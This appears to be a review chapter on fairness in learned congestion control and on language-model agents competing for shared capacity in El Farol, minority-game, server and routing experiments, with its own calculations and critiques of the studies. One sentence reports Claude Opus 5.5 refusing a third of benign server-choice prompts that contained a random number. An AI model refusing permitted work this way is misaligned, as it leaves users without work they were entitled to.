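In the student project *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) retrained Aurora and tested it in a simplified simulator. Two Aurora senders averaged 0.90 on Jain's fairness index. For two senders, the index is 1 when they get equal shares, 0.90 when one gets twice as much as the other, and 0.5 when one gets everything. When competing with Cubic, the default TCP algorithm in Linux, Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput.

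Making Aurora's loss penalty four times as large reduced this ratio to 5.2. Adding a penalty for exceeding its fair share raised the ratio to 13, although that penalty had been tuned for competition with another Aurora sender. When Mbrice and Liu strengthened the fair-share penalty, even the split between two Aurora senders became much less equal, with a score of 0.64. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the sender learned to claim bandwidth before its competitor arrived. Each version was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

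Later systems were more exposed to competition between senders. Orca combined reinforcement learning with Cubic, and Sage learned from recordings of existing algorithms, including some in which they competed with Cubic. Astraea trained several senders together and included fairness in their reward, so its senders are collaborative learners.

### How learned senders compare with Cubic and BBR

*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compared Vivace, Orca, Sage and Astraea with Cubic and BBRv3. BBR is a hand-designed algorithm from Google that estimates the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time. The experiments took 404 hours on an emulated network and covered 6,270 data flows. Most experiments used a 100 Mbps link and round-trip times of 20 to 200 milliseconds. The buffers held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the data needed to fill the path.

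To test how senders respond to change, Mazilu and colleagues also ran one sender at a time for five minutes. Every ten seconds, they picked a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds.

| Algorithm | Two senders, equal round trips | Two senders, unequal round trips | One sender, changing bandwidth and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivace | Fair, but no fairer than Cubic | Sender with the shorter trip dominates | Much worse than Cubic and BBRv3 |
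| Orca | Worse than two to one with medium buffers | Very unfair with medium and large buffers | Rate collapses when delay jumps |
| Sage | Mostly fair | Fairer than Cubic only for smaller differences | Lowest average throughput |
| Astraea | Fair within its training range | Close to equal | Less than half the optimum |
| Cubic | Fair, but slow to converge with large buffers | Unfair, especially with small buffers | Best |
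| BBRv3 | Fair except with large buffers | Depends on buffer size | Close to Cubic |

Training several senders together clearly helped Astraea, but mainly under conditions similar to those in its training, which used round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When four Astraea senders shared a link with 200-millisecond round trips, they quickly settled on very unequal rates, and the first to start kept most of the bandwidth.

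Vivace's results also show how much its fairness theorem depends on equal conditions. A Vivace sender updates once per round trip, so a sender with a shorter round trip learns faster and takes more of the link. The faster commuters in Michailidis and colleagues' simulations had a similar advantage.

With four senders and 20-millisecond round trips, every algorithm used most of the link's capacity, though Orca did somewhat worse with small buffers. At 200 milliseconds they all did worse, Vivace most of all. With medium and large buffers, Sage added the least delay and Astraea also kept it low, while Cubic and BBRv3 built up long queues.

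Trying to keep delay low can put learned senders at a disadvantage against Cubic, which fills the buffer until packets are lost. With medium or large buffers, Astraea responded to the growing delay by giving up most of the link. With small buffers and several Cubic senders, Astraea instead got at least ten times as much throughput as the average Cubic sender, and Orca got nearly 100 times as much. The same algorithm can therefore get far less or far more than its fair share of a link, depending on the buffer size, which it cannot observe.

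The learned senders did badly in the changing network partly because they use the shortest round-trip time they have measured as a baseline. If the path becomes longer, they wrongly attribute the extra delay to congestion and slow down. They coped better with random packet loss of up to 5%, which slowed Cubic severely. In that test, Vivace did better than the three systems trained by reinforcement learning.

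Mazilu and colleagues left out Aurora because it had performed poorly with competing senders in their earlier study. They also could not test Jury, a newer system designed to stay fair outside its training range, because its code was unavailable.

### Starvation on a well-used link

Unfairness can be far worse than two to one. In 2022, Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, proved that many algorithms designed to keep delays short can starve a sender. For any ratio, however large, there is a situation in which one of two senders using the same algorithm gets that many times the other's throughput indefinitely. The theorem requires that:

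- the algorithm is deterministic
- a sender alone on a steady link eventually uses at least some fixed fraction of its capacity
- the delay on such a link settles into a bounded range
- delays unrelated to congestion can vary by more than twice the width of that range.

These algorithms map a wide range of rates to a small range of delays. For example, the older algorithm Vegas tries to keep a few packets in the queue. Four packets of 1,500 bytes cause a delay of 0.5 milliseconds at 96 Mbps and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 Mbps, so an error of 0.45 milliseconds in measured delay can change the rate tenfold.

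The proof first shows that two links exist with very different speeds on which the algorithm settles at almost the same delay. It then moves the sender from each link onto one shared link whose capacity is the sum of the two. Small extra delays make each sender's measurements match those on its original link exactly, so each keeps its original rate. The slow sender's measurements give no sign that more capacity is available.

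Arun and colleagues produced milder versions with real software. Two Vivace senders shared a 120 Mbps link with a 60-millisecond round trip, but one received its acknowledgements only in batches every 60 milliseconds. That sender got 9.9 Mbps and the other got 99.4, so together they used 91% of the link. Two BBR senders with different round-trip times got 8.3 and 107 Mbps.

Under the theorem's condition, delay variation of just over 6 milliseconds could starve a Vivace sender on this path, and Wi-Fi can add tens of milliseconds. The theorem shows that a harmful pattern of delays exists, not how often it occurs, but simple patterns were enough to cause harm in the experiments.

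Cubic and Reno, an older AIMD algorithm, were less vulnerable to uneven delays. In simulations where one receiver delayed its acknowledgements, the faster sender got about three times the throughput of the slower one. Large swings in the senders' rates repeatedly give the slower sender room to catch up. But a sender using either algorithm can starve when packets are lost for reasons other than congestion.

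*FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents the first algorithm proved to limit unfairness despite such variations in delay. Its senders use delay only to work out how many senders share the link, and estimate the link's capacity separately. If two senders share 100 Mbps and one wrongly counts three, it would aim for 33 Mbps instead of 50, which is unfair but far from starvation. In tests on Linux, FRCC stayed fair in conditions where leading alternatives starved senders.

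### What the network provides

Internet senders can safely find a link's limit by exceeding it. Unlike a transformer, a link cannot carry more than its capacity, so excess packets wait in a queue or are lost, whatever algorithms the senders use. A sender can usually retransmit a lost packet, although heavy loss wastes capacity and the retransmitted packet may arrive too late for a video call.

Feedback is also fast. At 30 milliseconds per round trip, a sender completes 8,000 rounds in four minutes, while the self-driving cars at the yield sign needed up to 8,000 days for as many trips. Learning that is too slow to be useful on a road may therefore be acceptable on a network link.

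Like the safety system that disconnected charging cars, dropping packets can hide excessive demand. The link keeps working whether senders exceed its capacity by 4% or 100%, but some senders may not get a reasonable share. A router can also enforce shares through fair queuing, which keeps each sender's packets in a separate queue and serves the queues in turn, so a sender that speeds up mostly lengthens its own queue. Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, notes that a better algorithm might save the cost of installing such systems, but only if no sender is malicious.

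## Language-model agents requesting a limited resource

Senders on an Internet link follow update rules that engineers wrote in advance. A language-model agent instead reads a description of its situation and some recent results, then replies with a decision. In most experiments the model isn't retrained between rounds, so the agent learns only by reading this history. Convergence theorems assume a known update rule, so they don't cover such agents, and the evidence comes from simulations. Many of these are versions of the El Farol bar problem, in which people independently decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded.

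### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and people know only the attendance in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares is wrong. For example, if they all expect fewer than 60 people, they all go and the bar is crowded.

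In Arthur's simulations, each person had several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and acted on whichever had been most accurate. Average attendance converged to 60, although people kept changing rules and attendance kept fluctuating. An average equal to capacity is not very safe, because if each of the 100 people went independently with probability 0.6, more than 60 would come in about 46% of weeks.

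Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the El Farol bar problem can be a potential game and studied people who learn only from their own payoffs. With probability 1 they approach a pure equilibrium, in which some people always go and the rest almost never do. Regulars usually have a good time, while the others tend to be disappointed when they go. If staying at home has a fixed value between that of a good evening and a bad one, attendance at the equilibrium exactly matches the bar's capacity, so the equilibrium is safe.

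### A payoff that allows permanent overload

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) adapts the bar problem to model shared infrastructure. In each round, N agents decide separately whether to request one unit from a system with capacity C. An agent gets +1 if it requests a unit and the system has room, or if it makes no request and the system overloads. Otherwise it gets −1.

Staying away therefore pays only when the others overload the system, which changes the equilibria. Mori and Johnson do not work these out, so the calculations below are not theirs. With four agents and a capacity of two, Rosenthal's potential takes these values:

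| Agents requesting | Payoff for requesting | Payoff for staying away | Potential | Move that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 | 2 | Start requesting, gains 2 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | Start requesting, gains 2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | None |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −2 | None |
| 4 | −1 | – | 0 | Stop requesting, gains 2 |

The game has two kinds of pure equilibrium. Exactly two agents request the resource in the safe kind, and exactly three request it in the other, which overloads the system in every round. Agents that move one at a time reach the safe kind if none of them is requesting at the start, and the overloaded kind if all of them are.

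Both equilibria are weak, meaning that some agents would lose nothing by switching. When exactly two others are requesting, an agent loses the same amount whether it requests a unit and overloads the system or stays away when there was room. It therefore has no reason to prevent the overload, even though its choice decides whether one happens. If the penalty for staying away when there was room were only half a point, that agent would stay away, and only the safe pure equilibrium would remain.

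Two agents could also always request the resource while a third never does and the fourth requests it at random. This is an equilibrium whatever probability the fourth agent uses, so the overload rate at equilibrium can be anything from 0% to 100%. An overseer who knows only that these agents have reached an equilibrium therefore cannot tell whether the system is safe.

There is also an equilibrium in which all four agents request with the same probability p. Each agent has three rivals. Requesting wins if at most one of them requests, and staying away wins if all three do. An agent is indifferent when these are equally likely:

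(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³, or 1 − 3p² + p³ = 0

The solution is p ≈ 0.653. At least three of the four agents then request the resource in about 57% of rounds. With three agents and a capacity of one, the same reasoning gives p = ½ and an overload in 50% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson compare their agents with a random baseline, in which each agent independently requests the resource with probability C/N. Average demand then equals capacity, and overload occurs in 31.25% of rounds with four agents and a capacity of two, or 25.9% with three agents and a capacity of one. The baseline is safer than the symmetric equilibrium, and agents win slightly more often (31% of the time instead of 28% in the four-agent game).

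The baseline, in which each of the four agents requests with probability ½, isn't an equilibrium. If three agents follow it, the fourth wins half the time by always requesting and only an eighth of the time by always staying away. Selfish agents would therefore abandon the baseline, so someone would have to impose it.

### What happened in 43 runs

Mori and Johnson ran 43 simulations of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents. The larger models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Agents knew N and C, saw their own results and the last five to ten rounds of total demand, and could not communicate. Nobody told them that the others were language models. The prompts also assigned personalities, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian, except to "neutral" agents.

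With four agents and a capacity of two, the results were:

| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Independent requests with probability C/N | 31.25% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 57% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that language models are not safe enough for this task and that smaller ones may be safer. The first conclusion is reasonable for these models and prompts. But the smaller models did about as well as the symmetric equilibrium, so their overloads could come from a payoff that penalizes holding back rather than from poor reasoning.

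The comparison between larger and smaller models is much weaker. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that N, C, model size, personalities and the method of adding randomness all varied across the 43 runs. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the two overload rates.

Personality alone had a large effect on overload. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of one, where every agent had the same personality, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The prompt for optimists told them to expect that the bar would not be too crowded. The 64-percentage-point range across personalities is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models, so a slightly different mix of personalities could explain that gap.

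Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. At least three of four agents must request a unit in any overloaded round, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a group of 42 whose average was 20.6%. If those runs produced the 72.5%, the group's average would be at least 23.5%, even if its other 23 members never took part in an overload.

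Newer generations have replaced all six models. The comparison mixes generations as well as sizes, since Claude 3 Haiku came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Later experiments tested newer models on the related task of choosing between servers.

### "Tribes" and regular users

Mori and Johnson used a clustering method to divide 154 agents into three groups by behaviour. The agents had no way to form alliances, although the paper's subtitle refers to "tribalism".

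| Group | Share of agents | Rounds in which they requested | Average longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds |

The agents' behavior largely matched their prompts. About three quarters of optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, and 58% of cautious agents were conservative. Three conservative agents never received a unit in 100 rounds. If each agent controlled a pump or a charger, an overseer that checked only for overloads would not notice that some agents had received nothing.

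A central finding for Mori and Johnson is that no group behaved like the random baseline, but a group can be safe without any agents that choose at random. Whitehead's learners also divide into those that always go to the bar and those that almost never do. This division is unfair, but it fills the bar exactly, without overload. The problem in Mori and Johnson's runs was that too many agents became regular users.

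### How correlation raises the variance of demand

Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overloaded the system because they reasoned alike and so requested at the same time. Let X_i be 1 if agent i requests a unit and 0 if it doesn't, with the same probability p for every agent. Each X_i has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). Total demand A is the sum of the X_i, so its variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

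Var(A) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose 100 agents each request one unit of the resource with probability ½. If they decide independently, demand averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a capacity of 60 leaves a margin of two standard deviations. If each pair of agents' decisions has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to nearly 23, and a margin of two standard deviations requires a capacity of about 96.

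The effect is milder in small groups. Suppose four agents follow one common coin toss in 20% of rounds and toss their own coins in the rest. The correlation between any two agents' requests is then 0.2, and with a capacity of two, overloads rise from 31% to 35% of rounds. If the agents always followed the common coin, the rate would be 50%, and every overload would involve all four agents.

Correlation can also be negative. If four agents took turns in pairs, ρ would be −⅓ and the bracket in the formula would be zero, so demand would be exactly two in every round.

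But correlation alone cannot explain the 72.5% overload rate. An overload requires at least three requests, so if average demand were two, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds. The larger models must therefore have requested more than the capacity on average. Four agents requesting independently, each with probability 74%, would produce the same overload rate.

The measured correlations were also small. Mori and Johnson calculated a diversity index for the single-personality groups, and its values imply typical correlations of about 0.06 to 0.14. The same index implies a correlation of about 0.19 for agents tossing coins, which can only be due to chance. Mori and Johnson's agents seem to have overloaded the system mainly by requesting the resource too often. Making their decisions more random would not fix that unless it also lowered average demand.

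### Better evidence that copies move together

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) measured correlation more directly, with newer models and one neutral prompt. They used the minority game, in which an odd number of agents each pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that this game is equivalent to the El Farol problem under certain conditions.

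In groups of 11 copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agents' choices were uncorrelated, and the variance matched that of independent coin tosses. Among copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, choices had an average correlation of 0.16. For that correlation, the formula predicts 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times the variance of coin tosses, and Chong and colleagues measured 2.59. The Flash-Lite agents lost an average of 0.26 points per round, about the same as coin-tossers would, while the Pro agents lost 0.40. When six Pro agents played against five Flash-Lite agents, the Pro agents did worse.

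This is a small pilot, with only two runs for the all-Pro group and 50 analysed rounds in each. The result with six Pro agents also doesn't require much insight from them, because if six of 11 agents tend to follow any common rule, they tend to end up in the majority.

Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number to help it choose differently from the others. The agents' choices mostly did not follow the number, and the Pro agents did not regain an advantage. Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model set the probability of a request and leaving the decision to a random draw outside the model, which would avoid this problem.

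Copies of one model also tend to choose alike in simpler tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of players open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Copies of the same language model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of humans. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, reduced the gap but did not close it.

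Using different models does not necessarily remove the correlation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their trades that mispricing did not explain. This part was more similar between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. However, in the paper's simulated market, more trading by language models kept prices closer to the true value when the information was accurate. Correlation is more clearly harmful when agents share a resource and need to do different things.

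Greater capability does not always make this worse either. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in games played once against a copy of the same model, without communication. Several open-weight models did very badly when the two players had to choose different actions, and size did not predict success among the open-weight models. Two hosted frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Because of the cost, the frontier models did not play the larger team games, which are more like sharing a resource.

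What agents can observe also matters. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play 20 rounds of El Farol with room for seven. All agents saw an anonymous summary of the previous round, and some also saw the past actions of particular agents they were linked to. The more they saw of one another's past actions, the lower the group's total reward tended to be. Among networks with the same number of links, the worst had two tight clusters joined by a single link. Hiding agents' actions from one another might therefore help the group, at least with this model, and an overseer could still see total demand.

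### Seven small models and a scalar disposition

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied the same kind of game with seven agents and capacities from one to six. The agents used small models of 124 to 410 million parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Johnson chose these models to represent devices that run a model locally, such as cars approaching a junction.

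These models do not reason about the game. In each round:

1. The model receives recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next digit.
2. A program outside the agent adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, x, is the model's forecast that there will be room.
3. The agent has a disposition d between 0 and 1. It requests a unit with probability dx + (1 − d)(1 − x).

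If x is 0.8, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and requests with probability 0.8, while an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and requests with probability 0.2. The forecast does not affect an agent with d = ½.

Where agents learn, only the number d changes. The models' weights stay fixed throughout. Johnson compared five levels of what the paper calls sophistication:

| Level | Models | Disposition | Grouping |
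|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Fixed | No |
| 2 | Identical | Adapts | No |
| 3 | Different | Fixed at 1 | No |
| 4 | Different | Adapts | No |
| 5 | Different | Adapts | Yes |

At level 5, agents join others with similar dispositions and leave if their group does badly. The grouping rule is part of the program, so the "tribes" are a design choice rather than a product of the language models. Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the other levels, running 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at each capacity.

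When capacity was scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it was plentiful, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. The paper concludes that C/N determines whether greater sophistication helps or harms.

### Intelligence or knowledge of capacity?

Level 1 agents are built to request with probability C/N, so their designer knew both the capacity C and the number of agents N. This gives them an advantage unrelated to their simplicity, because the other agents are given neither number. The program uses C to compute the forecast x, and rewards depend on C, but nothing sets these agents' average demand equal to capacity.

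At levels 4 and 5, demand is almost independent of capacity because the models' starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and so average ½. If all seven models made the same forecast x, the expected number of requests would be 3.5x + 3.5(1 − x) = 3.5, whatever the forecast or the capacity. Johnson reports that at level 5, demand stayed around three or four requests when capacity was higher than that.

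Agents with no intelligence can produce the same crossover. The table compares level 1 with seven agents that each toss a fair coin, and so together also request 3.5 units on average. The last column gives the equilibrium in which all seven request a unit with the same probability. The percentages are calculated from the rules of the game, not taken from the simulations.

| Capacity | Level 1, probability C/N | Fair coin | Symmetric equilibrium |
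|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 37% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 45% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 55% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 63% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 100% |

The coin-tossers overload the system more often than level 1 at capacities up to three, and less often at four and above. This crossover near C/N = 0.5 occurs without any learning, diversity or language model, because agents that always request about half the available actions will exceed a small capacity and stay below a large one.

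The last column also shows that Levels 4 and 5 had low overload rates at high capacity because their agents did not fully pursue their own payoffs. With room for six of seven agents, staying away can never win, because the other six cannot exceed the capacity on their own. Every agent should therefore request a unit if there is any chance of room, and in the symmetric equilibrium all seven do so in every round.

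The experiment therefore doesn't show that intelligence makes agents less safe when capacity is scarce. It varies diversity, adaptation and grouping among models that are all very weak by 2026 standards, and it compares agents that don't know the capacity with agents whose builder knew it. A fairer test would give every population the same information and change only the capability of the models. Johnson cites the earlier study's finding that larger models did worse as evidence that the problem isn't limited to small models, but that comparison has the confounds described above.

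The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is more convincing because both used the same models and random seeds. With 15 agents, grouping reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67. According to Johnson, groups of limited size prevent all the agents from moving together, which helps when capacity is scarce, but they leave demand more variable than necessary when capacity is plentiful.

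Johnson also found that some agents did well while the system failed. At a capacity of one, level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. An agent wins an overloaded round by staying away, so these agents mostly won by going without the resource, which would not help someone whose car needed charging.

For a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations, Johnson recommends identical, cheap software. If that means level 1, the cars would still overload the stations in 32% of rounds, and someone would have to tell them how many cars and stations there are. An operator that knew both numbers could instead schedule the cars to charge two at a time, which would prevent overloads.

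## Language-model agents sharing servers and compute budgets

Most of the models that played the bar game were small or are now out of date, and they only had to decide whether to turn up. Two experiments from late 2026 gave recent models tasks closer to real work. In one, agents tried to get jobs processed by two servers. In the other, they divided a budget of computing tokens among several users.

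As in the bar games, the agents reason from their prompts, and their model weights stay fixed between rounds. The convergence theorems for multiplicative weights, Cui and colleagues' separate learners and independent policy gradient therefore don't cover them. The methods for agents that see only their own payoffs also make each agent keep trying every option, but a language model explores only if something in its prompt leads it to.

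Results about the game itself still hold for language-model agents. A congestion game has Rosenthal's potential regardless of who plays it, and the bound on average cost for low-regret agents applies to any history of play in which their regret was low. An operator could measure the agents' regret afterwards, but no theorem guarantees in advance that it will be low.

### A server that has recovered

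In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. If a server receives more requests than it can process, a lottery decides which succeed, and the losers may try again. Server B can process two jobs per round. Server A is down for the first two rounds, then can process six jobs per round. But every agent reads a status report that is two rounds old, so A is listed as unavailable through the final round. Each agent is told to finish its own job, and the group has no shared goal.

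Agents can find out that A works only if one of them tries it. In one test, a program sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let the 12 agents that still had jobs choose freely. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of rules already in them, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word note explaining that A could recover, and would then stay up, had little effect unless the status report also used a more detailed layout. With both changes, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried A, compared with about 1% with the note and the compact layout. Six places per round could therefore go unused because of how the status report was formatted.

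In the next test, the program also had one agent use A successfully in the third round. This left nine agents with unfinished jobs and one round to go. If m of them choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

| Agents on A and B | Jobs completed | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B | Move that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 6 | 67% | – | A to B |
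| 8–1 | 7 | 75% | 100% | A to B |
| 7–2 | 8 | 86% | 100% | None |
| 6–3 | 8 | 100% | 67% | B to A |
| 5–4 | 7 | 100% | 50% | B to A |

The 7–2 split is an equilibrium, and it completes as many jobs as the servers can handle. Sending all nine agents to A is not an equilibrium, because an agent that moved to B would be certain to succeed. Agents that moved one at a time would end up at the 7–2 split.

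Even at this equilibrium, seven requests go to a server with room for six. If one agent waited, both limits would be met and eight jobs would still finish, but that agent would give up an 86% chance of finishing its own. The lottery makes the excess harmless, as automatic disconnection did for the charging cars. The experiment therefore measures wasted capacity rather than danger.

The nine agents can't talk to one another and all read the same prompt, so they have no obvious way to arrange who goes where. If each independently chooses A with the same probability, they complete the most jobs, 7.40 on average, when that probability is about 74%. Even then, they fill all eight places in only about 54% of rounds.

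### The same evidence, the same choice

Ezaki and colleagues tested five models, with 24 groups of nine agents in each condition. Only some groups saw a record of the successful request at A.

| Model | Jobs completed without the record | Jobs completed with it | Requests with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 215 of 216 to A |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 216 of 216 to A |
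| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 216 of 216 to A |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 212 of 216 to A |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 147 of 216 to B |

Only Sol's improvement was statistically significant. In four of the models, almost every agent acted on the record, but those agents then left B idle. Without the record, about half of the Luna and Haiku agents chose A, and their uncertainty spread them across the servers about as well as the accurate record did. Reasoning did not stop agents from leaving B idle, since Sol and Opus both ran with a medium reasoning setting. Gemini's agents split up, but too many chose the smaller server.

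For four models, the probability of choosing A was close to 1, which is a somewhat different problem from the correlated choices in the bar games. The agents could not see each other's choices, and treating them as independent draws from the same probabilities closely predicted the average number of completed jobs. The typical error was 0.056 jobs in the conditions where choices varied at all. An overseer looking for correlation would find none to measure in choices that never vary.

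Telling the agents that nine of them were competing didn't help either. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna moved towards A with one layout of the report and away from it with the other, so the average effect was zero.

Showing agents more of the recent traffic could make them switch servers together. In a separate test, server A's capacity stayed at six jobs and the agents saw how many requests each server had received. All 16 Luna agents started on A, the ten that failed moved to B, and the eight that still had jobs went back to A. When the researchers hid the request counts, the agents finished sooner.

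### Private numbers

In another condition, each prompt contained a random number between 0 and 1, with no explanation of its purpose. Either all nine agents in a group received the same number or each received a different one. Both versions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they had the same prompts overall and differed only in how those prompts were grouped.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
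|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol seems to have used the number to randomize its choice between A and B. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, and it chose B two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Agents with different numbers therefore spread out across A and B. When a whole group shared a high number, most of its agents could choose B, where only two could succeed. In the test above, seven of the 24 groups with a common number sent most of their requests to B and completed only two to four jobs. Sol's overall rate of choosing A was almost the same in both versions (160 and 158 of 216 requests), so the difference would not have shown up in statistics about individual agents.

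Haiku ignored the number, and Luna's small gain could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 was not in this comparison. In an earlier test, it refused a third of the requests that included a number, and its groups completed 5.71 jobs.

An explicit rule helped some of the models that ignored the bare number. When the instructions assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and let the rest choose, Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of its free agents also went to B. A stricter rule that assigned everyone else to A gave an average of 7.46 for both Sol and Haiku, which followed it exactly, but Luna did no better with it than with the looser rule.

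Agents that draw private numbers independently cannot average more than 7.40 jobs in the long run, because the number of agents that go to B still varies. The slightly higher averages come from the particular numbers drawn. If a single draw for all the agents always sent exactly two of them to B, they would complete eight jobs every time, and no agent would gain by disobeying it. This would be a correlated equilibrium like the one described earlier for three agents on two servers. Setting up such a draw requires someone who knows both servers' capacities and the number of agents, and that person could assign the jobs directly instead.

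### When crowding one server costs nothing

Suppose n jobs remain, the servers can process a and b jobs per round, and h rounds are left. If every agent keeps choosing A, the group loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs that it could have finished. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss is also two jobs if A's capacity is only three. With six jobs, or with nine jobs and a second round, it is zero.

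Haiku's results matched this formula exactly. Luna also lost nothing when there were six jobs or an extra round. But when A's capacity was reduced to three, showing Luna the success record lowered its average number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because the record drew agents away from B.

The extra round removes the loss only because the server can reject requests. In the first round, nine requests still reach a server with capacity for six. The same excess would overload an electrical transformer without automatic disconnection by 50%.

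### What agents read about past rounds

The nine agents each made only one decision. In a repeated game, agents also read about earlier rounds, and someone has to choose how to describe those rounds. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested eight descriptions on 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over 40 rounds in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*.

Eighteen language-model agents played two routing games. The first has two identical routes, so at equilibrium nine agents take each route, at a cost of 300 per agent. The second adds a free bridge that lets agents combine the two congestible roads. An agent that takes the bridge replaces a road that always costs 210 with one that costs at most 180. At equilibrium all 18 agents take the bridge and each agent's cost rises to 360, another case of Braess's paradox. Both games have a potential, which guarantees that agents reach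 an equilibrium if they switch to better routes one at a time, but these agents all chose at once.

The descriptions differed in whether they gave agents a full transcript or a summary, their payoffs or their regret, and only their own past choices or everyone's. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned in a round by taking the best route, so calculating it requires working out what the agent would have earned on the routes it didn't take.

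Summaries made the clearest difference. In the game with two routes, each route averaged fairly close to nine agents under every description. But agents with full transcripts kept crowding one route and then the other, so the quieter route carried only about 15% of them in an average round, compared with about 40% of agents with summaries. As with the drivers on two parallel roads, these swings were not visible in the average load.

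In the bridge game, agents came closest to equilibrium when they read a summary of their own choices and regrets. On average, 17.7 of the 18 agents then took the bridge, compared with 13.9 under multiplicative weights and 14.8 people in an earlier laboratory experiment. When each agent instead read full transcripts of everyone's choices and its own payoffs, an average of only 4.7 took it.

GPT-4o read the cost formulas before its first move and could have worked out that the bridge always had a lower cost, while multiplicative weights had only 40 rounds to find this out by playing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better learner. Reaching equilibrium also raised everyone's cost in this game.

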